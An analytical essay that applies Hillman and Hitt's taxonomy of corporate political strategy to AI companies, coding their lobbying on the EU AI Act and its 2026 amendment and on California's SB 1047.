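# Hillman and Hitt's taxonomy of corporate political strategy, applied to AI companies

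## The 1999 framework: three decisions a politically active firm makes

Corporate political activity means a firm's attempts to shape government policy in its favour. Firms lobby legislators, testify at hearings, donate to election campaigns, hire former officials and ask customers or employees to write to their representatives. Steelmakers, airlines, drug companies and arms manufacturers have long done this. Artificial intelligence (AI) developers joined them once governments began to write rules for AI systems.

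In *Corporate political strategy formulation* (1999), the management scholars Amy Hillman and Michael Hitt organized scattered earlier research into a decision tree. A firm that intends to be politically active chooses an approach (transactional or relational), a level of participation (individual or collective) and a strategy (information, financial incentive or constituency building). Hillman and Hitt also identified traits of firms and countries that make each choice more or less likely. Their taxonomy classifies only methods of influence, so two firms on opposite sides of a bill can fall into the same category, and whether a campaign succeeds does not affect its category.

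### What firms offer and what they want

The framework rests on the idea that politics is an exchange. A firm wants a policy, such as a subsidy, an exemption, a weaker rule, or a strict rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. In return, it can offer policymakers information, money or the support of voters. Bonardi, Hillman and Keim (2005) developed this idea into a theory in *The Attractiveness of Political Markets*. The demanders of a policy include firms, voters, interest groups and foreign governments, and the suppliers are elected politicians and career officials. Each issue is a separate market, so a firm may face many competitors on one issue and almost none on another.

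What suppliers of public policy will accept from a firm depends on their job. Elected politicians need votes and campaign money, and they want to know what voters prefer. Career officials don't face election, but they also value information and outside support, because public opinion and organised groups can affect their agency's budget, powers and prestige. Some may also respond to paid speaking engagements or travel. The money or votes that firms offer differ only in quantity, whereas information also varies in quality and in the reputation of its provider. A small company with rare technical knowledge may therefore be able to offer something that a far richer rival can't match by spending more.

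Bonardi and colleagues adopt a strong assumption from the economist James Buchanan, that no public interest exists apart from the aggregate of individual interests. On this view, an official who reads a company's technical report in the hope of writing a workable rule is still a self-interested party to a trade. Many readers will object to this assumption, but the 1999 categories do not depend on it, since an observer can record that a firm supplied a report whatever the official's motives were.

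### Approach: issue by issue, or lasting ties

A firm with a transactional approach acts when an issue that affects it arises. For example, it hires a lobbying firm to deal with a bill and lets the contract lapse after the vote. A firm with a relational approach maintains ties with policymakers across issues and in the periods between them. *The Impact of Diversification Relatedness on a Firm's Corporate Political Strategy* (Duevel, 2021), a master's thesis that restates and tests part of the 1999 article, lists the running costs of such ties: an internal government relations team, salaries for politically experienced managers, and offices in cities such as Brussels and Washington. The firm pays these costs even in years when it needs nothing from policymakers, but it can respond faster when a problem arises because its contacts are already in place.

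According to Duevel, Hillman and Hitt tied this choice to three traits, one of which is dependence on government. A company that relies on public contracts or is heavily regulated has reason to pay for permanent access, while one that seldom deals with the state can wait.

Product diversification also matters, particularly whether a firm's different businesses are related. Politicians tend to specialise. A tie to a senator on the foreign relations committee helps every division of a company that only exports arms, but it helps only one division of a conglomerate that also makes refrigerators. Hillman and Hitt called this asset "specialized political capital". They expected firms with related businesses to build it and unrelated conglomerates to go issue by issue. Duevel also cites Sadrieh and Annavarjula, who argue that a wider portfolio of any kind raises the chance that political activity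 will benefit at least one division. They found that diversification made firms more likely to lobby but did not significantly increase the amount of lobbying. Their result concerns whether a firm lobbies and does not show which approach it will choose.

The remaining trait is how corporatist or pluralist the country is. In a corporatist system, government settles economic policy through regular bargaining with a few large associations, typically of employers and of workers, that speak for whole sectors. In a pluralist system, many groups compete for policymakers' attention and none has a guaranteed role. Duevel suggests that firms in corporatist countries may appoint more politically connected directors because access to government is narrower there, which would make them more relational. Molina and Rhodes (2002), in *Corporatism*, describe a concept that scholars pursued almost obsessively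 in the 1980s, dropped in the early 1990s and took up again late in that decade, when new patterns of bargaining appeared. The label "corporatist" needs care because countries fit it to different degrees and can change over time.

### Level of participation: alone or with others

A firm can act individually, or collectively through a body such as a trade association. In *Building the firm's political (lobbying) strategy*, Vining, Shapiro and Borges (2005) argue that this choice depends largely on whom a government action affects. If it affects only one company, competitors have little reason to help, and the company must act alone or with its own suppliers and customers. A company in that position can usually make a more credible appeal to fairness. If a rule affects a whole industry in the same way, firms can act together.

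Many rules fall in between. Vining and colleagues cite research on the American drug industry, where companies that expected to meet proposed federal standards more easily than their competitors lobbied for the laws imposing those standards. Food and Drug Administration regulation then seriously reduced smaller firms' research productivity, while the largest firms' sales rose substantially. An association that includes both firms that gain from a rule and firms that lose from it will struggle to agree on a position, and its members may well lobby separately.

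Resources also affect this decision. Political work has high fixed costs, and according to Duevel, Sadrieh and Annavarjula found that firms with larger sales are more likely to take it on. For a small firm, an association spreads those costs over many members. Secrecy, however, favors lobbying alone. De Figueiredo and Kim studied telecommunications companies that dealt with the US Federal Communications Commission and found, in Duevel's summary, that companies prefer to use their own employees to give regulators confidential information and hire outside lobbyists when nothing secret is at stake. Companies that keep secrets from hired lobbyists are also unlikely to share them with an association full of competitors.

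### Strategy: information, money or voters

The three strategies follow from the three things a firm can offer. Vining and colleagues, restating the 1999 scheme, divide the strategies by whether they reach the policymaker directly, as information and financial incentives do, or through other people, as constituency building does. A tactic is a single kind of act within a strategy.

| Strategy | What the firm offers | Route | Tactics |
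|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts, analysis, knowledge of what voters prefer | Direct | Lobbying, testimony, position papers |
| Financial incentive | Something of material value | Direct | Campaign contributions, paid speaking engagements, paid travel |
| Constituency building | The support of voters or organised groups | Indirect | Grassroots campaigns among employees, customers or the public; work aimed at the media |

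The policymaker's position narrows a firm's options, since a career official has no use for campaign money. The options also depend on the issue. Most voters know nothing about most bills, because learning about them takes effort and one voter's effort changes nothing, so a firm that wants to mobilise voters over an obscure clause must first pay to inform them. Bonardi and colleagues also consider whether an issue is new or concerns an existing policy, since this affects how many competitors a firm will face.

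Definitions vary between authors, which affects any count of political acts. Vining and colleagues use "lobbying" for every attempt to communicate information to political actors, including indirect attempts through the media or coalitions. They would therefore count a newspaper campaign against a bill as lobbying, whereas the 1999 framework classes it as constituency building. They also observe that lobbying is the main form of political strategy for many firms, and that some of these, including IBM, made no political contributions. Researchers who studied the tobacco industry later added categories such as policy substitution, which means promoting a voluntary code or a different rule in place of the one proposed.

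### An invented developer makes the three decisions

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI developer with 600 employees and one product, a language model it sells to hospitals. Its home country has pluralist politics. A legislator introduces a bill that would require outside safety tests before the release of any model above a certain size.

Larkfield has a single line of business in a heavily regulated field, and both company traits favour a relational approach. It hires a former staff member of the legislature's health committee, who meets the same few legislators every couple of months, even in years with no pending bill. Pluralist politics make this approach slightly less likely, because Larkfield has other ways to reach government. If Larkfield were one division of a conglomerate that also sold tyres and films, the framework would predict that it would hire a lobbying firm for this bill alone.

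For the level of participation, Larkfield chooses both collective and individual action. Six developers would have to pay for the tests, so their trade association submits a joint paper on the cost. Larkfield's model is also just over the size threshold, and Larkfield argues that point alone because no other developer has the same problem and some would be glad to see a competitor delayed.

The company then uses all three strategies. One of its engineers testifies about how long the tests would take (information). Its political committee gives to the campaign of the legislator who chairs the hearing (financial incentive). Its sales team asks hospitals to write to their representatives (constituency building).

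Two approaches, two levels and three strategies give twelve combinations, and Larkfield has used several of them in a month. Level and strategy are visible in each act, but approach is harder to see. Taken by itself, the engineer's testimony looks like a response to one bill. Only the record of earlier meetings with the same legislators shows that it was part of a lasting relationship.

### Duevel's test in the arms industry

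The same difficulty affects the test of the diversification prediction in Duevel's thesis. Duevel found no earlier evidence on this question. The sample started with the 49 American companies on a 2019 list of the world's 100 largest arms producers. Duevel excluded 12 that disclosed too little about their finances, businesses or leaders, leaving 37 with data for 2009 to 2019.

Duevel measured relatedness using four-digit industry codes, whose first two digits mark the broad industry. If *P* is the share of a firm's sales in one code, total diversification is the sum of *P* × ln(1/*P*) over all the firm's four-digit codes. Unrelated diversification is the same sum over two-digit codes, and related diversification is the total minus the unrelated part. A firm with half its sales in each of two lines within one broad industry has total diversification of ln 2, about 0.69, and unrelated diversification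 of zero, so its related diversification is 0.69. If the two lines are in different broad industries, both sums equal 0.69 and related diversification is zero.

The formula also gives zero to a firm with a single line of business, which is as specialised as a firm can be. Duevel therefore manually set the scores of the eight such firms to 1.5, just above the highest calculated score of 1.33. Another flaw is that the score rises with the number of related lines. A firm with four equal lines in one broad industry scores 1.39 and a firm with two scores 0.69, although all the lines within each firm are related.

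The study's proxy for the transactional approach was payments to outside lobbying firms as a share of sales, and its proxy for the relational approach was former politicians and officials in the company. The regressions controlled for the share of sales made to government, company size and profitability.

| Outcome | Predicted effect of relatedness | Change per one-point rise in the relatedness score |
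|---|---|---|
| Payments to lobbying firms, as a share of sales | Lower | 0.013 percentage points lower |
| All politically connected directors, as a share of the board | Higher | 3.3 percentage points higher |
| Directors from civilian government | Higher | 8.7 percentage points higher |
| Directors from the military or intelligence services | Higher | 5.5 percentage points lower |
| Connected people in two senior executive posts | Higher | No significant change |

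Three of the five predictions held. The drop in lobbying is small in absolute terms but large relative to the average, 0.021 per cent of sales. Duevel's discussion section gives the drop as 1.3 percentage points, which cannot be right because the heaviest spender in the sample spent only 0.16 per cent. To explain the result on military directors, Duevel guesses that specialised arms makers already know the armed forces well, while a mixed company has to bring that knowledge in. Boeing, which got 30 per cent of its revenue from defence, had the highest share of former military directors, at 25 per cent.

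Firms that made a larger share of their sales to government had more connected directors and executives, as Hillman and Hitt would expect, but they also spent more on lobbying firms. In this industry, dependence on government seems to go with more political activity of every kind, and there is no sign that lasting ties replace hired lobbyists.

Duevel's measure is weak because it treats all lobbying payments as transactional. A company can retain the same lobbying firm for ten years and have it meet the same committee staff throughout, which clearly fits the definition of a relational approach. Duevel left campaign contributions out of the transactional measure because firms tend to build a relationship with a party by giving to it regularly. The same reasoning applies to a lobbying contract that a firm renews every year. Duevel even cites research by Hutchens and colleagues that separates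 relational from transactional lobbying. Specialised firms may therefore pay less because they lobby less, or only because they use their own staff more.

For the board results, Duevel recorded each firm's board only once, for the most recent year, and used that figure for every year of the decade. The 289 observations in each regression therefore repeat data on the boards of at most 37 firms, so the statistical tests overstate how much evidence there is. The thesis offers modest support for one prediction, in one industry with unusually close ties to its government.

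### Whether a political exchange can hold

Greiner, a later writer on corporate political activity, objects to describing it as an exchange. A company cannot sue a senator who accepts its help and then votes the other way, so the bargain can't be enforced the way a sale can. Politicians also hold views before any company approaches them. If a legislator has opposed regulation for twenty years, a contribution from a company that also opposes it may have bought nothing, even if it looks like a trade.

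Whether a firm becomes politically active depends partly on the issue. Bonardi and colleagues begin with the American steel industry, where older companies had been politically active for years. U.S. Steel markedly increased its efforts only in late 2001, shortly before the 30 per cent import tariff of 2002. The industry's heavy dependence on government explains why steel companies lobby, but not why U.S. Steel lobbied more at that point. Bonardi and colleagues argue that firms enter a political market when it is attractive, and that it is more attractive when few others are competing to shape the policy.

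Competition is fiercest on election issues, the few questions that matter to large numbers of voters. Media coverage and campaign speeches make information about these issues easy to get, so more people take part. On other issues most voters stay uninformed, and firms have the advantage. That advantage grows when a policy brings large benefits to a few and small costs to many. Import barriers for sugar are the standard example, because each domestic producer gains a good deal while each shopper loses too little to organise against them. Politicians also benefit from low rivalry, since they can satisfy one group without angering another.

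On such an issue, a legislator often has no settled view and no voters watching. The legislator loses little by agreeing with the firm, so the firm hardly needs an enforceable promise. Enforcement matters least when the firm provides information, because a report that changes a legislator's mind has its effect before anyone could break a promise. Lasting ties also reduce the need for enforcement. Duevel, drawing on Sadrieh and Annavarjula, describes relational connections as resting on good faith, with both sides wanting them to continue. A politician who expects to want the firm's help next year has a reason to keep a promise this year.

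These points do not support the exchange account in every case. A one-off contribution to a politician with a long public record, on an issue that voters follow closely, still counts as a financial incentive in the 1999 scheme. But the firm may only be helping to elect someone who already agreed with it, and the payment alone is not enough to tell whether an exchange took place.

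## Classifying political acts, worked through on the EU AI Act

To classify a company's political acts, a coder needs a record of what the company did and written rules for sorting it. The European Union's AI Act is a convenient case because companies lobbied over it for years and left many public traces. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date, gives the main dates. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in 2021. The Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, added the chapter on general-purpose models, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Both bodies amended the Act in 2026.

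### A coding procedure

Coding means assigning each recorded act to a category by written rules, so that a second person can check the result. One way to code corporate political activity is as follows.

1. Fix the firm, the issue and the period. "OpenAI, the AI Act, April 2021 to July 2024" is narrow enough to search. "AI companies and regulation" is not.
2. Choose the sources in advance. For the EU these include the Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their spending, as well as responses to public consultations, open letters, and documents that officials release on request.
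3. Write one line for each act, with the date, who acted, who received it and what it contained.
4. Count each tactic once per policy, however many sources report it.
5. Assign the strategy by what the firm offered and to whom, and the level by who acted. Call the approach relational only if the record shows contact with the same policymakers on at least two issues, or at a time when no proposal was pending.
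6. Give the rules and the uncoded lines to a second person, and publish how often the two agreed before they discussed their differences.

The firm's arguments belong in a separate column, because it can make the same argument through different tactics. It can say "This rule will cost jobs" in a private meeting, a consultation response or a television advertisement, which are three tactics that fall under two of the 1999 strategies.

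The choice of sources can greatly change the result. In a consultation, everyone answers the same questions, and no journalist selects which answers to report. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before it proposed the Act. Businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other organisations all supported some regulation, but businesses were less worried about AI and wanted laxer rules than the others. This gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Each business submission would count as an information act. But the sample includes only organisations located in the EU, and a consultation doesn't show what companies later told officials in private.

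Interviews can fill part of that gap. Padeiro's master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), used confidential interviews to study how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council. The thesis assumes from the start that this lobbying was influential, so it is weak evidence of influence. A coder can still use what the officials remember about who met whom.

### The precedent from tobacco

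The main model for this kind of work is *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (Savell, Gilmore and Fooks, 2014), a review that found 1,754 articles and kept 48. It included only articles that dealt with the industry's attempts to influence marketing rules between 1990 and 2013 and supported their claims with verifiable evidence. Much of this literature draws on internal company documents that became public through American lawsuits. Few such documents are available for AI companies.

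Savell and colleagues began with Hillman and Hitt's three strategies and added a category when they found acts that fitted none of them. They ended with 18 tactics in six strategies.

| Strategy | In the 1999 scheme? | Times counted | Most common tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes | 44 | Meetings and correspondence with policymakers (23) |
| Constituency building | Yes | 42 | Alliances with other industries and trade organisations (15) |
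| Policy substitution | No | 32 | Voluntary codes (18) |
| Legal action | No | 15 | Lawsuits or threats of lawsuits (9) |
| Financial incentive | Yes | 2 | Jobs for influential people (1), gifts and similar inducements (1) |
| Weakening opponents | No | 2 | Neutralising or discrediting critics (2) |

The three added categories account for 49 of the 137 counted uses, or 36 per cent. A coder using only the 1999 scheme would have had to leave those uses out or force them into categories that don't fit.

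Policy substitution accounts for most of the difference. When Malaysia considered banning tobacco advertising, the industry wrote its own "Code for the Marketing of Cigarettes". In Australia in 1991, it backed the weaker European health warnings over the larger ones ministers had proposed. German tobacco officials drafted a mild advertising rule as an alternative to a ban, and their government was to propose the rule in Brussels without disclosing its origin. The legal category covers lawsuits and preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Savell and colleagues found preemption only in the United States.

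Some of the counts depend on how the categories are defined. Savell and colleagues counted 11 uses of active collaboration between tobacco companies as constituency building. In Hillman and Hitt's 1999 framework, working with competitors is a level of participation and could accompany any strategy. Without those 11 uses, constituency building falls to 31, just below policy substitution. Savell and colleagues also list public hearings under media work, a part of constituency building, whereas Hillman and Hitt put testimony under information. Anyone who compares AI companies with these tobacco figures has to classify acts the same way or recalculate the figures.

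The low figure for financial incentives probably reflects the sources. Savell and colleagues believe the industry used them far more often than twice, and advise readers to treat all the counts as a rough guide. Their once-per-policy rule prevents a well-documented fight from dominating the counts, but it also gives one meeting the same weight as fifty.

The lead author extracted the data, and the other two checked it by reviewing a random half of the articles. They disagreed only about categories, and more often about arguments than about tactics. All three then reread everything in the disputed category until they agreed. The article doesn't report how often they disagreed, so a reader can't tell how much the final table depends on the written rules and how much on the discussion.

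### How often two coders agree

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI companies, does report how often two people labelling the same material agreed. It uses its own list of 27 mechanisms of capture, or ways an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, instead of the 1999 categories. The list ranges from lobbying and political contributions to bribery, sponsorship of research and "ethics washing". Two people independently labelled each of 100 news articles. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35.

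An exact match was a demanding standard. The final data contain 249 labels, about two and a half per article, and the coders had to pick the same set from 27 options. Some disputes would disappear in a simpler scheme. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both coders recorded that a company had disregarded the law, but only one added that it had misinterpreted the law, because the company publicly claimed to have complied. With a single category for breaking the law, they would have agreed. Several definitions also require coders to judge the company, such as whether its ethical claims lack "meaningful actions" behind them. The 1999 categories depend only on what the firm offered and to whom, which is easier to observe. Even so, the coders shared no labels on 35 articles, which is a lot for people who had helped to develop the scheme and worked from a common codebook.

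Some mismatches came from overlooked evidence, and others from different readings of a definition. One article reported that Mistral, a French AI developer, had partnered with the German defence company Helsing, apparently to get closer to the German government. One coder labelled this "economic coercion of government" and the other didn't. The team then limited the category to explicit threats and removed the label from this case.

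The same study shows that the choice of sources affects the findings. Birhane and colleagues took 25 of their articles from a collection that researchers had compiled in a private forum, and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles in the smaller set and 3 per cent of those in the larger one. For officials who moved between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. Reuters reported on lawsuits, summits and announcements, but much of the lobbying in Brussels involves none of these. Someone who coded AI companies from news reports alone would conclude that they seldom lobby.

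### The EU record, coded

The codings in the next table are new, not taken from a published study that applies the 1999 taxonomy by name to AI companies, and no second person has checked them. They cover only the best-known political acts, not all lobbying on the AI Act.

| Act | Strategy | Level | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sends EU officials a paper on general-purpose AI | Information | Individual | Unclear |
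| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in 2023 that the company might leave the EU | None | Individual | Transactional |
| European executives publish open letters | Constituency building and information | Collective | Transactional |
| Mistral takes on Cédric O, a former French minister | None by itself | Individual | Relational |
| Companies comment on drafts of the Code of Practice | Information | Mostly individual | Unclear |
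| Companies sign the Code | None (compliance) | Individual | Does not apply |
| Companies ask for a delay to the Act | Information or constituency building | Both | Unclear |
| Companies ask for other rules in place of the Act's | Policy substitution | Both | Unclear |

OpenAI's paper is the easiest to classify. Time magazine reported on it in June 2023, after the Commission released it on request. The company argued that a general-purpose model should not count as high-risk merely because a customer might put it to a risky use. Because the company gave this analysis directly to policymakers, the paper is an information act. Whether the approach was transactional or relational is unclear without a list of OpenAI's meetings with the same officials on other subjects.

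Policy substitution is best limited to cases where the firm proposes a replacement, such as a voluntary code or another law, that would serve the same purpose as the proposed rule. OpenAI's paper doesn't meet this test, because it asked to narrow a definition. If asking for a different rule were enough, the category would include most lobbying, since nearly every request for an amendment does that.

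The open letters have features of both the information strategy and constituency building. The Financial Times reported in June 2023 that executives of European companies had attacked the draft Act, and in July 2025 another group, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The letters addressed policymakers, as information acts do. But the signatories also published them and gathered support from many industries, and Savell and colleagues class both press work and alliances with other sectors as constituency building. Coding the letters under both strategies is defensible if that rule is set beforehand. The number of letters to count also depends on how "one policy" is defined. Airbus is coded with one open letter if the original Act and its later amendment are treated as a single policy, and with two if they are treated as separate policies.

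Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and later became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral. Birhane and colleagues cite the case as an example of the revolving door. Savell and colleagues count a job for someone in an influential role as a financial incentive, but O left office before Mistral existed, so the company was not paying a serving policymaker. It gained someone with contacts in government. Duevel used the presence of former officials inside arms makers to measure a relational approach, and the same reading suits Mistral's appointment of O. The appointment is not classified as a separate strategy, but if O then met a minister on Mistral's behalf, that meeting would be an information act.

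The Code of Practice shows why a voluntary code is not always policy substitution. The Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Code, which appeared in July 2025, describes how they can meet them. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to official technical standards. Only those standards bring a legal presumption that a company has complied. Unlike the Malaysian cigarette code, which was meant to make a law unnecessary, this one helps companies comply with an existing law. Signing it is therefore a step towards compliance, and a coder can leave it out of the political record.

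Companies helped draft the Code, which was a political act. Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, state that successive drafts grew weaker until protections for human rights became optional. Comments on a draft fall under Hillman and Hitt's information strategy, and they match a tactic that Savell and colleagues list, technical work alongside policymakers. Classifying the comments this way cannot establish whether they caused the changes.

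None of the acts in the table is a financial incentive. The Commission's officials are unelected, so campaign money is of no use to them. Savell and colleagues suspect that the tobacco literature missed some gifts or job offers, and the record here could be missing some too.

### Why a threat to leave has no category

In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act and would stop operating in the EU if it could not. A few days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

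A company that threatens to leave offers policymakers no information, money or voters' support, so the threat fits none of Hillman and Hitt's strategies. The company is warning policymakers that they will be worse off than they are now unless they change the rule. Even if OpenAI's threat is read as an offer to stay, it doesn't fit the exchange account, because the company already served European customers and staying would have given officials nothing they lacked.

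Altman's remark comes close to fitting each of the three strategies, so three coders could each choose a different one and have a reason for it. If no developer could meet the rule, he was giving legislators information they needed. The remark also reached the public through the press, as constituency building often does. Losing a popular service would cause material harm, which resembles a financial incentive, but the harm would fall on Europe's users and businesses, while a financial incentive goes to the policymaker.

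The extra categories from the tobacco study don't settle it either. They cover threats of legal action, but a company can withdraw its product without going to court. Savell and colleagues argue that such threats, like attacks on opponents, bring policymakers no benefit, so a model built on mutually beneficial exchange may be "limited and naïve". That criticism is fair for threats, but weaker for the information and constituency-building categories, which together held 86 of the 137 uses in the tobacco study.

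Birhane and colleagues have a suitable category, "economic coercion of government", but they restrict it to explicit threats. Altman's remark is a borderline case because he promised to try to comply first. A workable coding rule would count a statement as a threat when the speaker names both the harmful consequence and the legal requirement that would trigger it. Altman named both, so his remark would count, and his later assurance would be coded separately. Coders would not have to guess whether he meant to frighten legislators or was only describing a technical limit.

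### The push for delay

Companies that wanted more time have largely got it. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken some duties for industry and postpone others (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). Members of the Parliament approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 16 June 2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June.

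The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were originally due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Other parts of the Act stayed on schedule, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

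A request for more time leaves the rule unchanged, so under the narrow test it is not policy substitution. Savell and colleagues use the category more broadly and include efforts to stop an expected policy from taking effect, which could cover a long postponement. A request to move a product out of the Act and into another law meets even the narrow test, because it promotes one rule in place of another. The amendment makes this change for machinery. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the existing machinery regulation (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

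The outcome is poor evidence of what lobbying achieved. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards by April 2025, and they missed that deadline and the next one. The amending law gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared. The law also tightened some rules. It bans AI systems that produce fake nude images of real people, and it cuts providers' extra time to mark AI-generated content from six months to three.

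Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that companies find the wider simplification programme too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and the changes more cosmetic than real.

By the autumn the dispute had moved on to a companion proposal on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents. The Council of the EU announced the governments' position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). A week later the campaign group LobbyControl published *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), which describes a massive lobbying campaign by large technology companies, with support from Germany and Ireland, to weaken data protection. This is a new issue, so the coder needs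 a new record for it. That record also helps with the entries marked "unclear", because a company that met the same officials about the AI Act, its amendment and then data protection would have a relational approach.

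## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Companies trying to stop or change it had to persuade both the legislature and the governor, who could veto it. The bill applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The June version, as described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), would have required these developers to write a safety protocol before training, be able to shut the model down, assess whether it could cause "critical harm", and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Critical harm included mass casualties and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill also provided for outside audits, protected whistleblowers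 and let the state's attorney general sue. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

### The letters of 2024

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill. The company argued that the federal government should handle risks with national security implications, and it named three bills in Congress that it supported. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did mention the bill's safety protocols, but it objected to state agencies enforcing them rather than to their content.

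The letter is an information act by a single company. It also counts as policy substitution under the narrow test used for the EU AI Act, because OpenAI promoted federal rules in place of the state's. It is less clear whether the letter contains a threat. OpenAI quoted a member of Congress who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Unlike Sam Altman in London in 2023, OpenAI did not say it would do either itself. A coding rule for threats should therefore also require that the speaker control the harmful consequence.

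Meta had written in June that there were no benchmarks for the tests the bill contemplated and that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Google told lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

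The trade associations wrote to officials at every stage. In March, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told a Senate committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The coalition's *Floor Alert* (2024) in August urged a "no" vote and pointed to many members' voluntary commitments to the White House. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, sent a separate veto request with seven other groups, arguing that the harms were theoretical and that the bill would damage California's economy. The R Street Institute, a think tank, is among the signatories listed in its *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, so a collective letter may not come only from companies.

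The codings below are new, like those for the EU, and the last column lies outside the 1999 scheme.

| Act | Strategy | Level | Request or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's letter | Information, policy substitution | Individual | Oppose |
| Meta's and Google's letters | Information | Individual | Oppose |
| Anthropic's July letter | Information | Individual | Support only if amended |
| Anthropic's August letter | Information | Individual | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
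| Trade associations' letters | Information, some policy substitution | Collective | Oppose, then veto |
| Andreessen Horowitz's campaign site | Constituency building | Individual | Oppose |
| Y Combinator's founders' letter | Constituency building, information | Collective | Oppose |
| AI company employees' letter | No company act shown | Does not apply | Support |
| Letters from members of Congress | No company act shown | Does not apply | Oppose, then veto |

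### One tactic, opposite ends

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill in its current form. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", under which the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked, so regulators might impose the wrong ones. It proposed instead that developers be required to publish a protocol of their own design and be honest about following it, and that they share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

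Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Its letter covers most of the main requests.

| Anthropic's request in July | Result, by Anthropic's account in August |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm occurs | Mostly adopted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
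| Make the quality of a protocol count in deciding liability | Adopted |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though another agency received some of its powers |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud computing | Not adopted |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report incidents | Not adopted |

The taxonomy classifies Anthropic's two letters and OpenAI's letter the same way, as information acts by a single company, even though they took different positions. Anthropic withheld its support for the bill in July. Four weeks later, it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, and OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill the same day. The classification also can't show whether Anthropic's amendments were good. Anthropic called the amended bill "substantially improved", while the Future of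 Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said the changes softened key provisions.

### Who organised the campaigns

Constituency-building requires a firm to mobilise other people. A coder therefore needs evidence that a company organised a letter before classifying it as that company's constituency-building, even if many people signed it.

That evidence exists for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. It put up a website opposing SB 1047, according to *Bloomers 5 SB 1047 support update* in From the New World, a newsletter that also opposed the bill. The firm also wrote directly to Wiener on 2 August, predicting that the bill would hinder innovation and investment (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). The website is constituency building and the letter is an information strategy. Both should be attributed to the firm, and to the companies it has invested in only if they joined in.

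Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, circulated a letter that more than 130 founders signed. Supporters of the bill pointed out that almost no start-up spends $100 million on a model. Opponents answered that start-ups build on free open-source models, which larger developers might stop releasing for fear of liability. The letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener (2024) called this false. The bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's testing, which is a much narrower offence. The letter counts as constituency building even if the warning was false.

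On 9 September at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so signatories from those companies were going against the company position. Anthropic leaned towards the bill, and xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly backed it, but that does not show that either company arranged for its staff to sign, so the letter is best not attributed to any company.

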